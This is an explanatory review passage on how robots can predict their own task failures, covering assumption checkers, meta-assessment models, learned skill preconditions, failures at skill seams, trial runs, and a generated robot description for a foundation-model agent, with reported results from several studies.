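Predicting a failure before the robot moves could prevent it. Huang, Gu and colleagues use the term "pre-execution confidence" for scores based on the first observation alone. In tests by Keller and colleagues, such scores were only slightly better than guessing within a task. Engineers can instead work out which conditions a skill depends on and have the robot check them. To place a cup, for example, the robot needs a clear camera image, a gripper that closes and a free space on the shelf.

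### Checking a list of assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list the assumptions the robot's software depends on and write a small program, called a checker, for each one. Some checkers test the software's inputs, such as whether the camera image has little noise. Others test its results, such as whether the robot's map stays consistent. Before the robot moves, it can mainly check the inputs.

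A violated assumption doesn't always cause a failure, so the robot also needs to know how much each pattern of violations matters. It keeps the checker results from earlier runs, together with how long those runs took. During a new run, it looks for the past moments with the most similar checker results (15 of them in the navigation study). In the fuller version by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), each past moment gives one prediction:

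predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × η.

The planned time assumes that everything works normally, and η is the time the rest of the past run actually took divided by its planned time. Suppose the plan takes 100 seconds, the deadline is 150 seconds, and three equally similar past cases have η values of 1.1, 1.4 and 3. Multiplying the planned time by each value gives predictions of 110, 140 and 300 seconds. Two of the three meet the deadline, so the predicted chance of success is 67%. When some past cases are more similar than others, they count for more.

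In the navigation study, a simulated robot had to reach its charger within a time limit. The researchers added noise or distortion to its camera, changed its speed or made it drift to one side, and ran it 41 times in each of four mazes. In every maze, runs with more detected violations tended to take longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The robot then used runs from two mazes as past cases to predict outcomes in the other two. The predictions it made before moving were well above chance. Early in a run, the checkers were also more informative than the robot's speed and the distance it had covered. However, only the mazes were new, and the faults came from the same ranges as in the past cases.

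Cao, Gautam and colleagues also tested a real Sawyer arm, which had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. They recorded 30 trials as past cases and 30 for testing. Each set had 10 normal trials and 20 with altered camera settings. As in the navigation study, the checkers gave useful predictions early on.

The method takes a lot of work. The navigation robot's own software had about 1,100 lines of code, and the software for assessing it had more than 2,700. Designers may not need every checker, though, because the sensor checkers alone gave good early predictions.

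### When nobody listed the assumption

Three further tests show how the method can fail. In the first, a person spent a minute moving each block away just as the Sawyer arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects didn't work as intended, and no past case resembled this one. A predictor that used only the checkers kept forecasting success, although the robot would have failed if the person had continued. A predictor that used only progress, such as the time since the last completed move, forecast failure after 30 to 40 seconds.

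In a grid maze, the researchers added walls partway through a run. The robot began hitting walls often after step 29, but no checker tested for collisions, so the checker-based forecast didn't respond until step 36. In the third test, the navigation robot developed a drift more than twice as strong as any in its past cases. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot kept predicting for a long time that it would arrive on schedule.

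A new skill could cause the same problem. Suppose designers wrote the checkers for placing cups, and someone asks the robot to unscrew a jar. The camera, table and arm pass every check, but no checker tests whether the gripper can hold the lid firmly enough to turn it. The most similar past cases are successful cup placements, so the robot would forecast success. Measures of progress could reveal the mistake, but only after the robot had started.

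Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine whether the robot has the software for the task, which self-assessment also requires. Their robots used conventional mapping, planning and control software, whose assumptions a designer can work out. But many assumptions of a policy learned from demonstrations come from whatever the recordings happened to have in common. For example, if every demonstrated cup was empty, the designers may never think to write a checker for full ones.

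### Predicting whether the forecast is right

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates whether the first forecast is correct. It uses four numbers:

- the average distance to the most similar past cases
- the confidence of the first forecast
- the time so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

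The distance addresses the problem with the strong drift, because the robot can rely less on a forecast when no past case is close.

| Model | Navigation: AUROC | Navigation: calibration error | Sawyer: AUROC | Sawyer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First forecast, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First forecast with Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
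| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The second model's AUROC measures how well it separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones, not successes from failures. It is therefore not directly comparable with the first forecast's AUROC, although the paper treats the higher figure as an improvement. The 0.948 for the Sawyer arm means that the robot could usually tell which forecasts to trust, and it could use this to decide, for example, when to ask a person.

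The second model would probably be less accurate before the start, when the elapsed time and the completed share are both zero. When it used only the other two numbers, its AUROC was 0.781 for navigation and 0.759 for the arm, but those figures cover moments throughout the runs, not only before the start.

It also doesn't solve the problem of unlisted assumptions. The distance compares checker results, so if no checker tests for a jar lid, a jar with a lid would look like a familiar case, and the second model could rate the wrong forecast as reliable.

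### Learning the conditions from attempts

Engineers can have the robot learn the conditions a skill needs from examples instead of listing them. In robot planning, these conditions are called preconditions. *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) defines them as a classifier that takes a description of the task and returns the probability that the skill will succeed. A robot with several skills can then choose the one with the highest probability.

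Training such a classifier usually means running the skill in many situations and recording the outcomes. In *Search-Based Task Planning with Learned Skill Effect Models for Lifelong Robotic Manipulation* (2021), this took about 24,000 attempts at picking and placing a block and 8,000 at sliding a tray.

Sharma and Kroemer (2020), in *Relational Learning for Skill Preconditions*, needed far fewer real examples because they first trained a network on how pairs of objects affect each other. They generated about 100,000 simulated scenes with two simple objects, pushed one object in set directions, and recorded how it moved, turned and touched the other. The network learned to give similar embeddings to pairs that reacted in similar ways. For a reference pair, a similar pair and a different pair, training reduced

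max(0, d² to the similar pair − d² to the different pair + margin),

where d is the distance from the reference pair's embedding. Two blocks may both be "above" another block, one resting securely and the other about to tip, and the embeddings can capture that difference.

A second network combined the embeddings of all the pairs in a real scene and predicted whether the skill's preconditions held. The tests covered sweeping objects in a line, cutting food, and removing a block without toppling the stack. The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for this method, a network that reads the whole 3D scene at once, and a physics simulation of the scene.

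| Test | Pairs of objects | Whole scene | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping six objects of new shapes and sizes | 0.952 | 0.662 | 0.912 |
| Cutting with two objects nearby, trained with at most one | 0.804 | 0.741 | – |
| Cutting with four objects nearby, trained with at most two | 0.960 | 0.866 | – |
| Unstacking blocks of new shapes and sizes | 0.919 | 0.719 | 0.817 |

In sweeping tests with four familiar objects, the first two methods did about equally well (0.944 and 0.951). Looking at pairs did better with new shapes and with larger numbers of objects. The sweeping classifier trained on only 25 real scenes.

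This is good evidence that a robot can judge a new scene for a known skill before it moves. However, each skill had its own classifier, trained on examples of that skill. The network for pairs of objects could help with a new skill, such as unscrewing lids, but the robot would need labelled examples to learn what that skill requires. To use such examples efficiently, *Self-assessing and Communicating Manipulation Proficiency Through Active Uncertainty Characterization* (Lee, 2019) proposes that the robot choose situations near the boundary of what it can reliably assess, but it reports no results.

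### Can experience in other kitchens replace a trial?

Li, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*, tested how well past outcomes predict success in a new kitchen. A simulated mobile robot, controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) with fixed weights, had to find a spot from which it could open a drawer and then complete a second skill. The robot ranked possible spots by how well similar ones had worked in other kitchens.

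Choosing a spot based on past experience alone worked poorly. The chosen spot was unreliable in seven of 12 new kitchens when the second skill was choosing a measuring cup, and in 11 of 12 when it was sorting utensils. The researchers then required five successes in at most six trial runs. This requirement rejected every unreliable spot, but it also left many kitchens without an approved spot. In another test, 8.3% of kitchens ended up with a reliable spot if the robot gave up after a rejection, compared with 41.7% if it kept searching. The longer search took an average of 13 trial runs per kitchen.

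Past outcomes therefore helped the robot decide what to try first, but only attempts in the new kitchen showed whether a spot was reliable.

### Starting where another skill stopped

*A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes how a planner can build a longer task by choosing skills so that the effects of each one meet the preconditions of the next. The plan can still fail if those preconditions are incomplete. In one of Li and colleagues' two-skill tasks, the second skill failed in 37.5% of the runs in which the first skill, opening a drawer, had succeeded.

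*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure at "skill seams", the points where one skill ends and the next begins. The simulated robot had a separate policy for each kitchen skill, trained on demonstrations that began in a standard scene. From that scene, the policies succeeded in 79% of attempts on average.

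The main tests used ten three-skill chains that were chosen because the robot usually failed them. It completed the first skill in 88.5% of attempts, the first two in 34.3%, and all three in 7.6%. If each skill had succeeded 79% of the time regardless of what came before, the robot would have completed about half of the chains (0.79³ = 0.49). On a wider set of 20 chains, it completed the whole chain in 28.6% of attempts.

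To find the cause, the researchers returned parts of the simulated scene to their standard state whenever the robot stalled.

| Returned to the standard state | Completed chains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects the next skill doesn't handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The object the next skill had to move was typically within about 1 cm of its usual place. Most problems came from elsewhere in the scene, such as a drawer that an earlier skill had left open. A check of only the cup, the gripper and the shelf would miss these problems, so a precondition classifier would have to cover the whole scene.

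These failures were also consistent. At least one of eight attempts always succeeded from a standard start, but all eight failed from the seams the researchers tested. A forecast made before the skill starts might therefore work better here than in cases where the outcome varies between attempts.

Wagh and colleagues built a monitor that works only after the skill has started. It estimates from camera images how far the skill has progressed and raises an alarm if progress stalls. In simulation it had an AUROC of 0.903. They then tested it on a real Franka arm controlled by π0.5, running three chains 15 times each.

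| Real-robot test, 45 trials | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects | 0.625 | 0.46–0.79 |
| Unseen objects | 0.672 | 0.51–0.83 |

The researchers say that neither result can be distinguished from chance with so few trials. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the higher figure for unseen objects isn't evidence that the monitor works better on them. The alarm caught 50% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 26%. The result was probably weak partly because the monitor used a single external camera, which often couldn't show whether a grasp had failed.

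After an alarm, a separate learned policy restores the scene, for example by closing the drawer, and the robot retries the interrupted skill. In simulation, combining this recovery with extra training on imperfectly restored scenes raised the share of completed chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. Moving the arm back and retrying raised it only to 12.9%.

The real arm recovered three of 21 flagged attempts when it used a different restoring behaviour, prompted in words, and none of 19 without it. If restoring had no effect, all three recoveries would still fall among the attempts with restoring about 13% of the time. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and do not claim a higher overall success rate.

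Restoring the scene can also do harm. An open drawer may block the robot from placing a bowl on top of the cabinet, but the drawer must be open for the robot to put the bowl inside. In one simulated chain where the next skill operated the drawer, restoring the drawer lowered success from 32% to 21%.

### Reading a description of the robot

In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) give a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) a written description of its robot to help it judge requests. A program generates the description from the robot's configuration files and running software. The program lists the joints, sensors and available commands, and marks anything it can't establish as unknown. According to the description of the simulated TIAGo robot used in the tests, a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as commanded. Whether the gripper is still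 holding the object is unknown, because the robot has no sensor for this.

An agent built on the model reads the description, looks up objects on a map, inspects the robot's software and writes a program for the task. If the evidence doesn't support the request, the agent should report it as blocked.

The researchers asked the agent to write a program that would pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. They ran the test once with the description and once without.

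| | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | after 50.4 minutes | not within 110 minutes |
| Successful grasps | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Failed steps | 22 | 48 |
| Calls to the model | 103 | 186 |

The agent with the description then adapted its program to move a cube to the other side of a table. This took 94.5 minutes and included 34 failed steps. Eight of 13 grasp attempts succeeded. In a separate test, the mapping software found all 12 objects in a scene but listed one twice.

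The description seems to have helped the agent write a working program, though a single run of each kind is weak evidence. The results do not show how well the agent judges whether it can carry out a request, because both tasks were possible and the paper reports no test with requests the agent should have refused. The agent also discovered many of its errors only by trying.

A more direct test would include impossible requests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, has several kinds, including requests for objects that aren't there or abilities the robot lacks. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests how VLAs that can normally complete a task respond when a required condition is false. It warns that a VLA may carry on regardless.

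A description of the hardware is also not enough to judge a learned skill, because a robot may have a gripper strong enough to unscrew a lid but no training in how to do it. *INSIGHT*, a 2026 system for learning new skills (not the help-requesting method of the same name described earlier), keeps a list of the movements its VLA has trained on. A planner flags any step missing from the list, which could catch "unscrew the lid" before the robot moves. However, the system has no explicit preconditions, so a listed movement may still fail on a particular jar.

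### What the robot needs to know in advance

The methods differ in what people have to provide and in how much the robot must already have tried.

| Method | What people provide | Past attempts needed | Extra work for a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption tracking | assumptions, checkers, a planned time and a deadline | runs with and without violations | new assumptions, checkers and runs |
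| Second model | the same, plus a measure of task progress | a further set of runs | further runs |
| Precondition classifier | a way to identify the objects in a scene | labelled examples of the skill | new labelled examples |
| Search for a starting spot | possible spots and a test for success | runs in other kitchens and trials in the new one | new runs and trials |
| iAm.md | configuration files, running software and an object map | none | a record of what the policy has learned |

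Scores based on the first observation need little more than the demonstrations. The regret bound used to decide when a robot has enough demonstrations also requires a way to calculate a good policy for any reward function. For a new skill, iAm.md needs the least preparation, but nobody has measured how often its judgments are right. The methods with measured accuracy all relied on earlier attempts at the same skill.

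If supervised attempts are safe, a short trial may be the simplest source of evidence. Li and colleagues required five successes in at most six runs. A skill that works half the time would have about an 11% chance of passing, and one that works 90% of the time would have about an 89% chance.
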